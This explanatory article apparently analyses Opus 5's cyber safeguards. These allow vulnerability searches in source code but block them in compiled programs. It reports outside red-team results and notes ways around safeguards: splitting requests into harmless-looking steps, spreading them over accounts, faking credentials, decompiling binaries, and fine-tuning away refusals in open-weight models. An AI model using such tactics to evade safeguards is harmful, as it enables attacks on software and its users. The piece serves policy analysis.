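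Opus 5's safeguards let any user have the model search source code for vulnerabilities, but block the same search in compiled programs. Claude Fable 5's safeguards previously blocked both. Checking whether a request contains source code is easier than guessing a user's intentions. The change also lets programmers have new code checked before releasing it, and Opus 5's safeguards block fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's.

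This rule makes attacks on proprietary products harder, because outsiders usually have only the compiled program, but it gives little protection to SQLite, Linux or Ghostscript, whose source code is public. For those projects, the company is relying on defenders to use the model at least as well as attackers do. The boundary between source code and compiled programs is also not sharp, since a decompiler can turn a compiled program into approximate source code.

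Outside testers rarely got past the safeguards on an earlier version of Opus 5. Trajectory Labs completed one of a set of harmful tasks in about 100 hours. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed after 150 attempts at each task. These tests covered activities that Anthropic wants to block, so the results don't measure misuse of the source-code searches that it allows.

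Limits on use also have weaknesses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an attacker can split a suspicious request into harmless-looking steps or spread it across several accounts. People can fake the credentials needed for special access, while a small organisation with a legitimate need may struggle to meet the requirements. But a developer can correct a bad rule in days. Anthropic could permit source-code searches without retraining the model, whereas a developer who regretted filtering its pretraining data would have to train on the missing material.

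Filtering training data may be one of the few protections that stay with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the person running it can switch off outside classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals. But that person can also download millions of public fix commits and train the model on them.
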